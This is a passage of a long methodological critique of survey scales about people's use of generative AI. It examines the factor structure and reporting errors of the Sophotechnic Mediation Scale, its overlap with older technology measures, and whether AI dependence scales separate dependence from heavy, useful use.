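Campello de Souza suggests that the RMSEA may be high partly because the answers are ordered categories, such as "rarely" and "sometimes", rather than quantities. He therefore repeated the analysis with a method designed for such answers. The RMSEA rose to .131 for the whole sample and .191 for 2024, and the overall CFI fell to .898. The usual cutoffs come from work on the ordinary method, so they are only a rough guide here. But the results provide no evidence that treating categories as quantities caused the misfit.

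### Errors in the figures

Campello de Souza reports 78 degrees of freedom for the ordinal models, but a model with one factor and 13 questions should again have 65, which is the 78 correlations among the questions minus the 13 estimated loadings. He probably forgot to subtract the loadings.

Another index in the same results points to this explanation. The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) resembles the CFI but penalises models for estimating more quantities. The two are related by

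$$1 - \text{TLI} = \frac{df_{\text{baseline}}}{df_{\text{model}}}\,(1 - \text{CFI})$$

where the baseline is the same one that the CFI uses. It has 78 degrees of freedom, so with 65 for the model the TLI should be lower than the CFI, as it is in the ordinary analysis (.909 against .924). In the ordinal analysis the two are identical in every year, as they would be if he had given the model the baseline's degrees of freedom. If his χ² values are right, the correct RMSEA is .144 for the whole sample and .210 for 2024.

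The 2025 sample also has two reported sizes, 2,036 people in the sample description and 2,306 in the confirmatory analyses. Only 2,306 brings the total to 3,932, and only 2,306 reproduces the RMSEA reported for that year, so the digits in 2,036 are probably transposed.

Campello de Souza published the journal version in January 2026 with Antonio Roazzi and Agostinho Serrano de Andrade Neto. It corrects the title, which had given the total as 3,392, but leaves both errors in place. The journal received the manuscript on 15 December 2025 and approved it 13 days later. None of these errors changes the broad picture, but a careful statistical reviewer should catch them.

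### Does the large sample explain the misfit?

Campello de Souza defends the one-factor model mainly by arguing that, in a large sample, even small links between particular questions can inflate the RMSEA. A large sample does inflate χ², which grows with the number of people whenever a model is slightly wrong, but the RMSEA formula divides by the number of people to remove that growth. With the same degree of misfit in a sample of 500 workers, χ² would have been about 382 instead of 2,559, and the RMSEA would still have been .099.

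A fixed RMSEA limit allows a larger χ², relative to the degrees of freedom, when the sample is larger. TIBCO's *Noncentrality-Based Indices of Fit* explains that to keep the RMSEA below .05 with 400 people, χ² must be less than twice the degrees of freedom. By the same formula, with 3,932 people χ² can be almost 11 times the degrees of freedom. In Campello de Souza's data, it was 39 times the degrees of freedom.

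His own results also count against the defence. If large samples inflated the RMSEA, the smallest sample should have the lowest value, but it has the highest.

| Sample | People | RMSEA, ordinary method | RMSEA, ordinal method, as reported | Ordinal method with 65 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 526 | .121 | .191 | .210 |
| 2023 | 1,100 | .114 | .159 | .175 |
| 2025 | 2,306 | .099 | .133 | .146 |
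| All years | 3,932 | .099 | .131 | .144 |

The strong loadings provide a better defence. When questions depend heavily on one factor, little of their variance is left unexplained, and a small extra link between two of them counts heavily against the model. Campello de Souza found no gap larger than .12 between an observed correlation and the one that the model predicted. One of the pairs he singles out consists of the two checklists, on tools and tasks. In the ordinal analysis, the factor leaves 35% of the variance in the tools question unexplained and 26% in the tasks question. A gap of .12 between them would mean that these unexplained parts correlate at

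$$\frac{.12}{\sqrt{.353 \times .260}} = .40$$

The two checklist questions are substantially linked, and the model wrongly leaves out that link. But the link hardly affects the total score, because both questions are also closely related to all the others.

The other pair he names is confidence in wording requests and use of browser extensions, whose correlation he attributes to a shared belief in one's own technical ability. That explanation is less obvious, and he seems to have reached it after seeing the data. He writes that fit improved substantially once he allowed such pairs to correlate, but gives no figures. Two extra correlations would have to remove about 3,700 of the ordinal χ² of 5,375 to bring the RMSEA down to .08.

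David Kenny, a psychologist who maintains an online guide to fit indices, warns against choosing whichever index supports one's point. Campello de Souza reports all the main indices, so readers can judge for themselves, but he emphasises the SRMR and the loadings, which favour his model, and explains away the RMSEA. He also reports no rival model, such as one with separate factors for use and for knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether a single factor describes these answers best or only fairly well.

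### One attribute or an index?

Even a perfect fit would not show what the factor is. A one-factor model treats every answer as an effect of one attribute. Psychologists call this reflective measurement. On this view, anxiety makes people sleep badly, worry and avoid crowds, so a researcher can ask about any of these to learn how anxious someone is.

In formative measurement the answers make up the score instead:

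$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{13}x_{13}$$

The weights *w* show how much each answer counts. An index of socio-economic status works like this when it combines income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's status on the index, but an underlying status doesn't cause the pay rise. The parts of such an index needn't correlate, and leaving one out changes what the score means. In reflective measurement, leaving out one of many similar questions mainly makes the score somewhat less precise.

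A hypothetical example helps to show whether the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale is better treated as an index of separate things or as a reflective measure of one attribute. Suppose an employer runs a half-day course on the ethics of AI, and staff score higher afterwards because they know more about ethical guidelines and bias. If the scale is an index, their scores should rise, because they have gained one of the things it covers. If the scale is reflective, the course has either increased their internalisation of AI in an afternoon or changed two answers without changing the attribute. The second possibility seems much more likely, and it would make the higher score misleading.

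Campello de Souza's description of the construct sounds partly formative. He says that it includes managing interactions with AI, understanding its limits and biases, ethical awareness, and taking part in communities around it. He takes the single factor as evidence that these elements form one coherent way of thinking and acting, but this doesn't follow, because they could correlate for other reasons. Among drivers, hours on the road, knowledge of routes, confidence at the wheel and interest in traffic news probably all correlate, because some people drive for a living. Those correlations wouldn't be good evidence that all four express one inner attribute.

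The questions about use are another problem. According to the theory, people internalise AI because they use it a great deal. The tools they have tried, the tasks they have done and how often they use AI are therefore mainly causes of internalisation, but the factor model treats them as effects. Internalisation may also increase use, since people who have mastered a tool may turn to it more often. But a score that combines use with internalisation can't show whether one led to the other, and it makes a link with length of use easier to find.

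The habits and attitudes covered by the items may also influence one another directly. Someone who follows AI news hears about new tools, tries some of them, becomes more confident and joins a forum, where she hears about more tools. Answers about news, tools, confidence and forums would then correlate across people even if no single attribute lay behind them. Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, point out that most psychometric methods assume that researchers' questions have successfully targeted an attribute. The methods are not designed to show when that assumption is false.

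### Good statistics from nonsense

Andrew Maul, a psychometrician, showed in 2017 how little the standard statistics can establish by themselves. He took an eight-item questionnaire on whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the word "intelligence" with "gavagai", which has no meaning in English. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias, 2020) reports that the answers of 400 people had an alpha of .91, that two factors explained 99% of the variance the items shared, and that the gavagai scores correlated at .41 with scores on the original questionnaire. The gavagai scores also had small but statistically significant correlations with two personality traits.

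Respondents could still have guessed what sort of thing gavagai was, since the rest of each sentence made sense. Maul therefore ran one study with items in scrambled Latin and another in which the items had no text, only a number. Alpha was .96 in both, slightly higher than the .94 of the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale. He concluded that researchers should expect good-looking reliability and factor results from survey data by default, and shouldn't count them as positive evidence of validity.

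Rhemtulla and her colleagues thought he went too far. Respondents may have given the items a meaning of their own and answered consistently with it. The items were also nearly interchangeable, and answers to such items will correlate highly however people understand them. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called the resulting factor a "bloated specific", a narrow subject that looks like a broad attribute because a researcher has asked about it many times. Rhemtulla and her colleagues note that researchers usually have to work hard to get varied items to fit one factor. They would have been more alarmed if items picked at random from different questionnaires had fit one factor.

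Arias and co-authors tested this explanation by giving the gavagai items to 610 people and asking whether they had assigned the word a meaning. About 81% had, often "intelligence" or "personality". Alpha was .97 among people who chose either of those meanings, but only .55 among those who had no meaning in mind. Much of the consistency in this version therefore came from people who had given the word a meaning of their own.

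Their second study is more worrying for users of factor analysis. They asked 548 people how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit", described them. Alpha was .89 and a one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, with a CFI of .99 and an RMSEA of .019. Seven real adjectives for extraversion fitted much worse, with a CFI of .85 and an RMSEA of .145. Closer analysis of the invented adjectives found three groups of respondents rather than a continuous attribute. One group mostly chose the midpoint, another mostly rejected the adjectives, and the third answered more or less at random. The same people also answered seven ordinary items on unrelated subjects, which showed no common factor.

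A mixture of different groups can thus look like a single attribute, and workers' answers about AI could contain a mixture of this kind. Suppose that some workers barely use AI and the rest use it regularly, and that within each group the answers to different questions are unrelated. If *p* is the share of workers who barely use it and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the groups' average answers to question *i*, the covariance between two questions is

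$$\text{cov}(x_i, x_j) = p(1-p)\,d_i\,d_j$$

If workers fall into two groups, and their answers to different questions are unrelated within each group, the covariance between any two questions is a product of one number for each question. A one-factor model implies the same pattern, so it would fit perfectly. For example, suppose 30% of workers barely use AI and average 0.5 on each question, on a scale from 0 to 4, while the others average 2.2. If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 1, any two questions correlate at .38 and 13 questions have an alpha of .89. But the answers would only contain information about which group each worker belongs to.

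The real correlations are higher, and regular users surely differ from one another in how much they know and do. But Campello de Souza concludes from the distribution of scores that his samples mix adopters with non-adopters. He knows how many months each person has used AI, so he could repeat the analysis with regular users only to check how far this mixture produces the single factor. If the correlations fell sharply, much of that factor would be the difference between using AI and not using it.

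Campello de Souza's validation study reports no cognitive interviews about how workers understood the questions, and statistics can't replace such interviews. Interviews would be especially useful for the question on felt effects, since workers may differ in what they consider a profound effect.

### The case for a single score

The best argument for adding up the 13 answers starts with how varied the questions are. Workers ticked tools and tasks on lists, rated their confidence and knowledge, and reported how often they did various things. Someone who always picks the middle option can't do so on a checklist. The questions are also much less alike than Maul's were, so their high correlations are harder to dismiss as the result of asking much the same question 13 times. All the loadings are .64 or higher, and the dominant factor appeared in three separate samples.

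This argument has limits, because all 13 questions are about AI and a higher answer always means more of it. People who are enthusiastic about AI, or want to impress a student interviewer, could give higher answers to every question. But enthusiasm alone seems unlikely to explain why people who report more kinds of task also say they know more about ethical guidelines. A broad difference in how involved people are with generative AI is a simpler explanation.

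For some purposes a single score is enough. An employer who wants to know which departments have taken up AI could use the average, and separate scores for use, confidence and knowledge would probably rank the departments similarly. The score is less precise for individuals. With the 2025 standard deviation of .23 and an alpha of .94, a difference between two workers' scores is unlikely to be due to chance only if it is at least about .16. This doesn't account for any day-to-day variation, which the study didn't measure.

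What the questions have in common would be more accurately called involvement with generative AI. A worker who scores .7 probably uses AI for more tasks than one who scores .3, follows it more closely and feels more at ease with it. It would be reasonable to ask the higher scorer for help with a new chatbot, but her score gives little reason to believe that she now thinks differently when she works without one.

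## Does the score capture more than general technology use?

People who are quick to try new software will probably start using generative AI early, find many uses for it and feel confident with it. Their high scores on the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale could mostly reflect general comfort with technology. If that were true of most workers, the scale would be an old measure under a new name, which is the jangle fallacy. To check, Campello de Souza compared the scale with the Hypercultural Index, an older measure of how far people have internalised computers and the internet.

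The index has six parts, labelled hardware, software, access, internet, smartphone and analogies. The first five concern digital equipment and its use, and the last presumably covers the habit of drawing analogies from technology.

### The comparison with the Hypercultural Index

Campello de Souza first ran a cluster analysis, which starts with every item on its own and repeatedly merges the closest items or groups. He defined the distance between two items as 1 minus their correlation. When only two groups remained, one contained all 13 questions about AI and the other all six parts of the index. He then drew a two-dimensional map that places strongly correlated items close together, and a straight line could be drawn between the two instruments. The map adds little to the cluster analysis, because both are based on the same correlations.

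A scatterplot of the two scores showed a curved relationship. Up to about .4 on the index, people with higher index scores had only slightly higher sophotechnia scores. The relationship was strong between .4 and almost .8, then weakened somewhat. Campello de Souza infers that basic digital familiarity isn't enough for sophotechnia, that hyperculture provides a "necessary but not sufficient foundation", and that direct experience with AI matters more at the highest levels.

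At least part of the curve has a simpler explanation. Workers who have never used AI score at or near zero, and their scores can't go lower however little they know about computers. An easy and a hard arithmetic test would produce a similar curve among beginners, even though both measure arithmetic, because beginners differ on the easy test but nearly all fail the hard one.

His regression, which predicts the sophotechnia score from several variables at once, is more informative. The nine variables he kept explain about 55% of the differences between workers. Months of AI use account for 17.0% that no other variable explains, and the index for 6.7%. That 6.7% is only part of the overlap between the two scores, because it leaves out whatever the index shares with the other predictors. The nine unique shares add up to only 27%, so about half of what the regression explains is shared among predictors.

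Campello de Souza doesn't report the plain correlation between the two scores, but his coefficients limit how high it can be. The index has a standardised coefficient of .31 and a unique correlation with sophotechnia of .26. This implies that the other predictors leave (.26/.31)² = .70 of the variance in the index unexplained. Without the index, they explain about 48% of the variance in sophotechnia. The correlation *r* therefore satisfies

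$$r \le .31 \times .70 + \sqrt{.48 \times .30} \approx .60$$

The first term comes from the part of the index unrelated to the other predictors. The second term is the most the rest of the index could add. At a correlation of .60, the two scores would share 36% of their variance, so a worker's score on one is a poor substitute for her score on the other. This is better evidence for Campello de Souza's conclusion than the clusters he emphasises.

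He also tried to separate AI from other technology through the wording of the questions. Two of the scored questions, one on forums and one on counting on AI for decisions, use "as opposed to" to contrast AI with more general or basic digital tools. The wording is "beyond" in the question on ethical guidelines and in the unscored question on months of use.

Workers probably can't make this comparison reliably. Suppose a worker consults a chatbot once a day and runs twenty ordinary searches. She might say that she counts on AI "frequently" if she takes "as opposed to" to mean that she should leave searches out, but "rarely" if she thinks she should compare the two. The answer options run from "never" to "all the time", so she can't tell from them which reading is right. Even a worker who understands the question may rate herself highly because she feels comfortable with technology in general.

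### Why questions from one scale cluster together

Cluster analysis shows only that questions correlate more strongly within each instrument than between the two. A shared topic, answer format or wording can produce that pattern. All 13 sophotechnia questions concern AI, 11 have five answer options numbered from 0 to 4, and several repeat the phrase "AI-powered digital tools". Someone who picks a high number in one of these questions may do so in the next out of habit.

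Psychologists call differences in answers that come from how researchers ask, rather than from what they ask about, method variance. When several questions share a source of it, they speak of common method variance. One familiar source is agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with statements whatever they say. A simple way to represent it is to add a method effect to the factor model:

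$$x_i = \lambda_i F + \gamma_i M + e_i$$

where *M* is the effect of the method and γ<sub>i</sub> is its loading.

Suppose two scales measure the same attribute, which accounts for 40% of the variance in every answer, and each scale's own format and wording account for another 15%. Questions will then correlate at .55 within each scale and at .40 between them. A cluster analysis would separate the scales perfectly, even though they measure the same attribute.

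Method variance can also make scales that measure different things correlate. If agreement bias accounts for 15% of the variance in every answer on both scales, questions about two unrelated attributes will correlate at .15. With ten questions in each scale and correlations of .55 within them, the total scores will correlate at about .25. Researchers therefore can't assume that method variance always biases results in the same direction.

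Many researchers check for common method bias with Harman's test, which puts all the items from a study into one factor analysis and measures how much of the variance the first factor explains. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, used it on 77 items answered by 400 Chinese students. The first factor explained 27% of the variance, below the usual limit of 40%, so they concluded that common method bias was not a significant risk.

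The test is too lenient to support that conclusion. A bias that accounted for a fifth of the variance in every answer could easily pass the test, yet it would noticeably change the correlations between scales. Wu and colleagues included reverse-scored items and kept the survey anonymous, which should have helped. But they presented the four scales in a fixed order and told students what each section measured, so students who wanted to seem consistent knew how.

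### Stronger tests of distinctness

The correlation between the factors that underlie two scales is a better starting point than the correlation between their total scores, because random error in the answers weakens the correlation between totals. A factor model estimates the correlation without that error. If the estimate is close to 1, the scales rank people in nearly the same order, apart from random error.

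The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) gives a similar estimate without fitting a factor model. It compares the average correlation between questions from different scales, *r̄<sub>AB</sub>*, with the average correlations within each scale, *r̄<sub>A</sub>* and *r̄<sub>B</sub>*:

$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\bar r_A\,\bar r_B}}$$

Researchers usually want a value below .85, or below .90 when the constructs are closely related in theory. For the 13 sophotechnia questions, the average correlation is .554. The other values needed here are assumptions. If the six parts of the Hypercultural Index correlated at .40 on average, and at .30 with the sophotechnia questions, then

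$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{.30}{\sqrt{.554 \times .40}} = .64$$

and the scales would pass. If the correlation between the instruments were .42 instead, the ratio would be .89 and they would fail the stricter limit. A cluster analysis could well separate the two sets of items in the first case and also in the second, where the scales nearly duplicate each other.

The ceiling of .60 also limits this ratio, which is approximately the correlation between the two total scores divided by the square root of the product of their alphas. With an alpha of .94 for sophotechnia and an assumed .80 for the index, the ratio is at most about .69. It could reach .85 only if the index's alpha were about .53 or lower. The two instruments therefore very probably pass the test, although Campello de Souza doesn't report it.

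Passing the test doesn't rule out method variance. In the earlier example of two scales that measure the same attribute in different formats, the ratio is .40/.55 = .73, which is comfortably below the limit. Different versions of the test also don't always agree, so researchers should report both the ratio and the factor correlation. Among employees, He and colleagues' scales for inclusion of AI in the self and for AI identity had a ratio of .65, but their factors correlated at .81.

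A different kind of test asks whether the new score helps to predict something that matters once researchers already know the old one. For an outcome that correlates at *r*<sub>1</sub> with the old measure and *r*<sub>2</sub> with the new one, the two together explain

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

of its variance, where *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between the measures. Suppose that both correlate at .30 with job performance, so that the old measure alone explains 9%. If they correlate with each other at .20, adding the new measure raises the total to 15%. At .60 the total is about 11%, and at .90 it is only 9.5%, which would hardly justify the time that staff spend on a second questionnaire.

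Campello de Souza's regression doesn't answer this question, because it predicts the sophotechnia score from the index and other variables. To answer it, he would need to predict an outcome from both the sophotechnia score and the index. He notes that earlier work linked sophotechnia to job performance, career progress and quality of working life, but people who are good with computers may do better on all three regardless of their sophotechnia.

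The score's distinctness from the index is also limited evidence. A questionnaire that asked only how often people use AI, and for what, would probably pass the same tests. They show that involvement with AI differs from involvement with older technology, but that difference could consist entirely of AI use.

### Scales that borrow from older ones

The four-item AGAWA scale, which measures attitudes towards generative AI as a colleague, is more closely tied to older measures. It was developed from the Technology Acceptance Model and the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, two standard accounts of why people adopt technology. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* describes the attitude AGAWA measures as a more concrete version of the general attitude towards technology in the Technology Acceptance Model.

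Three of the items concern the benefits of AI or how much companies should use it. For example, one states that it "will prove to be a support in my professional work". The fourth, about having no moral objection to such help, departs furthest from the older models. The researchers gave the scale to 296 students and compared it with three other scales, two on fears about AI and one on belief in human uniqueness. They had adapted all three from scales about robots by replacing "robot" with "artificial intelligence". They did not include a scale of general attitudes towards technology, so these data cannot show whether AGAWA adds anything to such a scale.

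Researchers could test this by again replacing words in the items. If students answered the four items once about generative AI and once about, say, cloud software, a very high correlation between the scores would suggest that the items measure a general attitude to workplace technology. The evidence that the four items belong together also needs checking. A one-factor model of four items has 2 degrees of freedom, but the published χ² of 38.1 and RMSEA of .061 imply 18. The reported fit must belong to a larger model or contain an error.

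The AI Self-Efficacy Scale should be easier to distinguish from its predecessors, since its developers wrote it to measure confidence with the distinctive features of AI rather than with computers in general. Wu and colleagues describe its 22 items as covering assistance, human-like interaction, comfort and technological skills. But some of the items they quote don't concern confidence in one's own ability. "I find that AI technologies/products are helpful for learning" is a judgement about AI, close to what technology acceptance researchers call perceived usefulness. The comfort item measures how relaxed people feel when they interact with AI, which is nearly the reverse of measuring anxiety. Only "AI technologies/products jargon does not baffle me" plainly concerns competence, and someone with a general technical background could agree with it after little contact with AI.

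Results from 350 teachers at a Chinese university fit this suspicion. In *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, Wu and Wee (2026) found that computer science teachers had the highest AI self-efficacy and the lowest AI anxiety. The two scores correlated at −.59, but the link shrank to a standardised coefficient of −.11 once Wu and Wee controlled for gender, age and academic subject. They also cite a study in which the self-efficacy scale predicted teachers' use of AI to design lessons after controlling for earlier experience with technology. That is useful evidence, but controlling for computer self-efficacy would be a stricter test, because experience with technology isn't the same as confidence with it.

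| AI scale | People | Correlations with other measures | General technology scale included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGAWA | 296 Polish students | Fear of interacting with AI −.56; fear of human-like AI −.44; belief in human uniqueness −.23; frequency of AI use .57 | No |
| AI Self-Efficacy Scale | 400 Chinese students | AI literacy .52; AI anxiety −.48; AI dependence −.49 | No |
| AI Self-Efficacy Scale | 350 Chinese university teachers | AI anxiety −.59 | No |

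The correlations in the table are moderate, so the scales in each pair are not interchangeable. But every comparison is with another measure about AI or a scale adapted to AI, so the correlations can't show how much of the score reflects general technology use.

Cecil, Kleine and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health practitioners' perceptions and adoption intentions of AI-enabled technologies*, did include general measures. They surveyed 392 practitioners in Germany and the United States about AI tools for diagnosis, treatment, feedback and practice management. Alongside readiness for AI and anxiety about it, they measured technology self-efficacy and affinity for technology interaction, which is the tendency to seek out and explore technical systems.

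Affinity for technology predicted adoption of all four kinds of tool, even when the models included the AI measures (coefficients from .17 to .28). A researcher who left affinity out might therefore credit an AI scale with predictions that partly reflect a general liking for technology. Technology self-efficacy had negative coefficients in the same models, from −.21 to −.49, although Cecil and colleagues had expected positive ones. Predictors that overlap heavily can produce such reversals, so it would be risky to conclude that confidence with technology makes practitioners less likely to adopt AI.

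Cecil and colleagues also checked whether their measures were distinct by merging some of them, and found that models with separate measures fitted better. But they merged AI measures only with each other, and did the same with general measures. To test whether the AI scores capture more than general technology use, they would have had to merge technology self-efficacy with readiness for AI.

### What happened with earlier technologies

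Davidson, Shaw and Ellis (2022), in *Fuzzy constructs in technology usage scales*, examined earlier questionnaires that claim to measure separate problems with digital technology. Across three studies, many of the scales aligned with a single construct, which the researchers call poorly defined and which sometimes overlapped with existing measures of well-being. The four scales they analysed cover smartphone addiction, internet gaming disorder, social media addiction and problematic series watching, according to the University of Bath's *Fears over technology addictions and disorders may be unjustified shows research*. People who scored high for smartphone addiction, for example, were also likely to score high for gaming disorder.

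Some of this overlap may be real, since a person who struggles to put down a phone may also struggle to stop playing a game. But giving one tendency four names would mislead anyone who wanted to know how a particular technology affects people.

Scales for different technologies also contain similar items. *An Analysis of Problematic Media Use and Technology Use Addiction Scales* sorted the items of 50 questionnaires about the internet, smartphones, video games and social networks. Compulsive use and negative outcomes accounted for more than half of the items, and a scale's structure was unrelated to the technology it covered. These findings concern problematic use, so they don't transfer directly to scales of skill or internalisation. They are more relevant to scales of AI dependence, some of which borrow from work on internet addiction.

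### Predicting correlations from wording

If items on different scales mean much the same thing, a computer should be able to detect the overlap before anyone answers them. Hommel and Arslan (2025) built a model for this purpose in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*. It turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists.

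They began with a general language model, which handled opposites badly. It rated "I am the life of the party" as slightly closer to "I keep in the background" than to "I make friends easily". They trained it to recognise contradictions, then trained it further on the actual correlations between about 74,000 pairs of items from published data. To test it, they recorded its predictions for 246 new items and gave the items to an online sample of 387 people, after exclusions. The predicted and actual correlations correlated at .59 for single items and .84 for whole scales. Without this training, the general model reached only .33 for single items.

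A researcher could enter a new AI scale alongside an older scale of computer confidence and get an early warning if they overlap. Hommel and Arslan recommend such uses but say that researchers must always check the predictions against people's answers. For single items, accuracy was .75 within occupational psychology but only .34 among attitudes, which is discouraging for attitude scales such as AGAWA.

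It isn't obvious what successful prediction means. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) raises the possibility that people answer similar items similarly even when the underlying constructs don't overlap. On this view, some correlations between scales reflect language more than they reflect people. But Hommel and Arslan trained their model on real answers, so it may also have learned which habits and feelings tend to occur together.

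Cases where wording and answers disagree are therefore especially useful. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) review a study of psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in people's answers but not in the wording. The symptoms probably occur together in patients even though people describe them differently. Researchers could look for the same pattern in the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale. If workers' answers about browser extensions and ethical guidelines correlated much more strongly than the wording predicts, similar phrasing would be unlikely to explain the correlation.

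### When overlap is no objection

Defenders of AI scales can reply that they should expect overlap with older measures. Campello de Souza argues that new forms of mediation build on earlier ones but can't be reduced to them. In his data, at every length of AI use, workers who scored above .60 on the Hypercultural Index had higher sophotechnia scores than those who scored below .60. For comparison, pupils who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at algebra, but an arithmetic exam can't replace an algebra exam.

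This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a scale just because it correlates with an older one. It also leads to a testable prediction. If AI skill builds on digital skill, many workers should be good with computers but poor with AI, and few should be good with AI but poor with computers. Campello de Souza could count both groups in his data. If hyperculture is necessary for AI skill, the second group should be almost empty.

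AI skill may depend less on digital skill than the reply assumes. Chatbots accept requests in ordinary language, which Campello de Souza himself regards as one of their main differences from earlier tools. A lawyer who struggles with spreadsheets may be very good at explaining what she wants and at spotting a weak argument in the answer. If many workers are like her, a high correlation between the scales would need another explanation, such as enthusiasm for technology or a habit of giving oneself high ratings.

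## Do dependence scales separate dependence from heavy, useful use?

Many people use AI all day because it helps them work well. A dependence scale should give them lower scores than it gives people who have lost skills, or who want to use AI less and can't. Otherwise it measures much the same involvement with AI as the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale, but calls it dependence.

### Where the scales come from

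*Generative artificial intelligence dependency* (Goh, 2025) introduced the Generative AI Dependency Scale as a thesis project. According to *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026), the scale's developers wrote 30 items based on research on internet and smartphone addiction, revised them to suit AI, and kept 11. The developers' studies in the United States and Singapore supported three factors: cognitive preoccupation (a persistent focus on AI and an urge to use it), negative consequences (harm to performance and self-confidence), and withdrawal (distress when AI is unavailable).

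Zhu and colleagues reworded the Internet Addiction Test, a 20-item questionnaire from the 1990s. They kept 15 items, nine on integration and habit and six on lost autonomy. They say their scale measures functional reliance and not addiction, although they adapted it from an addiction test.

*Effect of GenAI Dependency on University Students' Academic Achievement* (Jia, Pan and Neary, 2025) uses media system dependency theory, a 1970s account of mass media. The theory holds that people depend on a medium when it controls information they need for their goals. This kind of dependence can be harmless, as when a farmer depends on weather forecasts. But the 12 items Jia and colleagues wrote also cover anxiety when AI is unavailable, which resembles a symptom of addiction.

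Wu, Ni and colleagues, in *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*, present the AIDep-22, which covers emotional, functional and cognitive dependence and loss of control. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, deliberately moved away from framing dependence as addiction. Their 12 items measure two separate kinds of dependence, Instrumental Dependency (relying on LLMs for help with decisions and tasks) and Relationship Dependency (treating a chatbot as a companion).

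| Scale | Factors | An answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Dependency Scale, 11 items | Cognitive preoccupation, negative consequences, withdrawal | "My decisions are often influenced by generative AI" |
| Reworded Internet Addiction Test, 15 items | Integration and habit, lost autonomy | "People around me have commented that I can't work/think without AI" |
| Media system dependency scale, 12 items | Affective, behavioural, cognitive | Preferring to use AI even for tasks one could do alone |
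| AIDep-22 | Emotional, functional, cognitive, loss of control | Being unable to do academic tasks without AI (from its developers' definition of dependence) |
| LLM-D12 | Instrumental, relationship | "I feel much more rewarded and pleased when completing tasks using it" |

A satisfied user could truthfully give several of these answers. For example, a manager whose company requires her to check an AI forecast before ordering stock would have to agree that AI often influences her decisions.

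### The addiction template

Addiction researchers often look for six components. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), and she uses it to change her mood. She needs more of it for the same effect (tolerance) and feels bad without it (withdrawal). It causes conflict or harm, and she returns to it after trying to stop (relapse). When a gambler thinks about betting all day, keeps raising her stakes and borrows money from friends, these signs together point to a serious problem.

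The Generative AI Dependency Scale keeps preoccupation, withdrawal and negative consequences. Its developers dropped mood regulation because it overlapped too much with negative consequences. They dropped tolerance because, as Alkan and colleagues explain, growing efficiency with AI doesn't necessarily follow the pattern of conventional addiction. Unlike a gambler who raises her stakes because each bet excites her less, an accountant may extend her chatbot use from tax research to letters and spreadsheets because she gets more done in each hour of use.

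That was sensible, but the same reasoning applies to some of what they kept. The accountant may also think about AI a lot if her firm has asked her to redesign its procedures around it, and she may be irritable when it stops working an hour before a deadline. Only harm is hard to explain as a side effect of doing her job well.

Others have been less careful to separate growing use from dependence. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale*, the interview-based study, presents a scale with a factor called Intensity of Use. One item, as listed by Zhang, Leng and Xu, is "I intend to increase my usage of GAI to enhance performance". Further items cover copying AI text without changes, trusting AI completely, and feeling uncomfortable when not allowed to use it. A total score therefore mixes use, reliance, trust and withdrawal, even though someone who pastes AI text into routine emails all day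 might not mind having to stop.

### Two workers with the same score

Marta and Jonas are two hypothetical insurance claims assessors. Each assessed ten claims a day until their employer brought in a chatbot that summarises files and suggests decisions, and raised the daily target to 30. Two years later, both answer 5 on a scale from 1 to 6 for all six instrumental items of the LLM-D12, so each scores 30 out of 36. They agree that AI is their go-to for decisions, that they turn to it even when they could decide alone with some effort, and that they feel less confident and somewhat uneasy without it. They also find work more rewarding with it and sometimes lose track of time.

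Marta is uneasy without the chatbot because 30 claims a day leave her no time to read the files. On a day when the system fails, she assesses ten claims and does it as well as she ever did. Jonas is uneasy because he has forgotten many of the rules. That same day, he assesses six claims and makes mistakes he would not have made two years ago. He has also tried several times to reach his own decision before looking at the chatbot's, and has given up each time.

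If the employer lowered the target to ten, Marta would be fine without AI, but Jonas would not. Marta does depend on AI in the way a lorry driver depends on a lorry, since she could lose her job without it. She needs a realistic target for days when the system fails, whereas Jonas needs practice.

The Generative AI Dependency Scale should do better here, because its items on negative consequences let Jonas report harm. If he answers 4 out of 5 to all 11 items, he scores 44. Marta also answers 4 to the seven items on preoccupation and withdrawal, but 1 to the four on negative consequences, so she scores 32. The total separates them if Jonas has noticed his decline. But a colleague whose situation may be nothing like Marta's would score 33, one point more than her, by picking the neutral 3 throughout. An employer would learn more from separate scores for preoccupation, withdrawal and negative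 consequences than from the total.

Alkan and colleagues found that the withdrawal items had an alpha of .92 in their Turkish sample, compared with .78 and .79 for the other two factors. To explain the higher alpha, they conjecture that people who have organised their professional routines around AI may all feel its loss in a similar, acute way. If they are right, the withdrawal score partly reflects how people's jobs work.

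Users' answers to the LLM-D12 also show a gap between finding AI useful and feeling bad without it. On average, the 526 British users agreed slightly that AI was their go-to for decisions (3.90, where 3.5 is neutral) and that they felt more rewarded when using it (3.99), but they tended to disagree that making decisions without it felt uneasy (2.77). The average over all six instrumental items, 3.53, hides this difference.

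### Addicted to friends

Satchell and colleagues (2021) made fun of the addiction template in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire*. They reworded items from widely cited social media addiction scales to be about spending time with friends, then validated the result in the usual way with 807 people. The items formed three factors, and scores were fairly stable over four weeks and correlated with personality in plausible directions. They classed 69% of their sample as addicted to their friends, using the same kind of rule that social media researchers had used to identify addicts.

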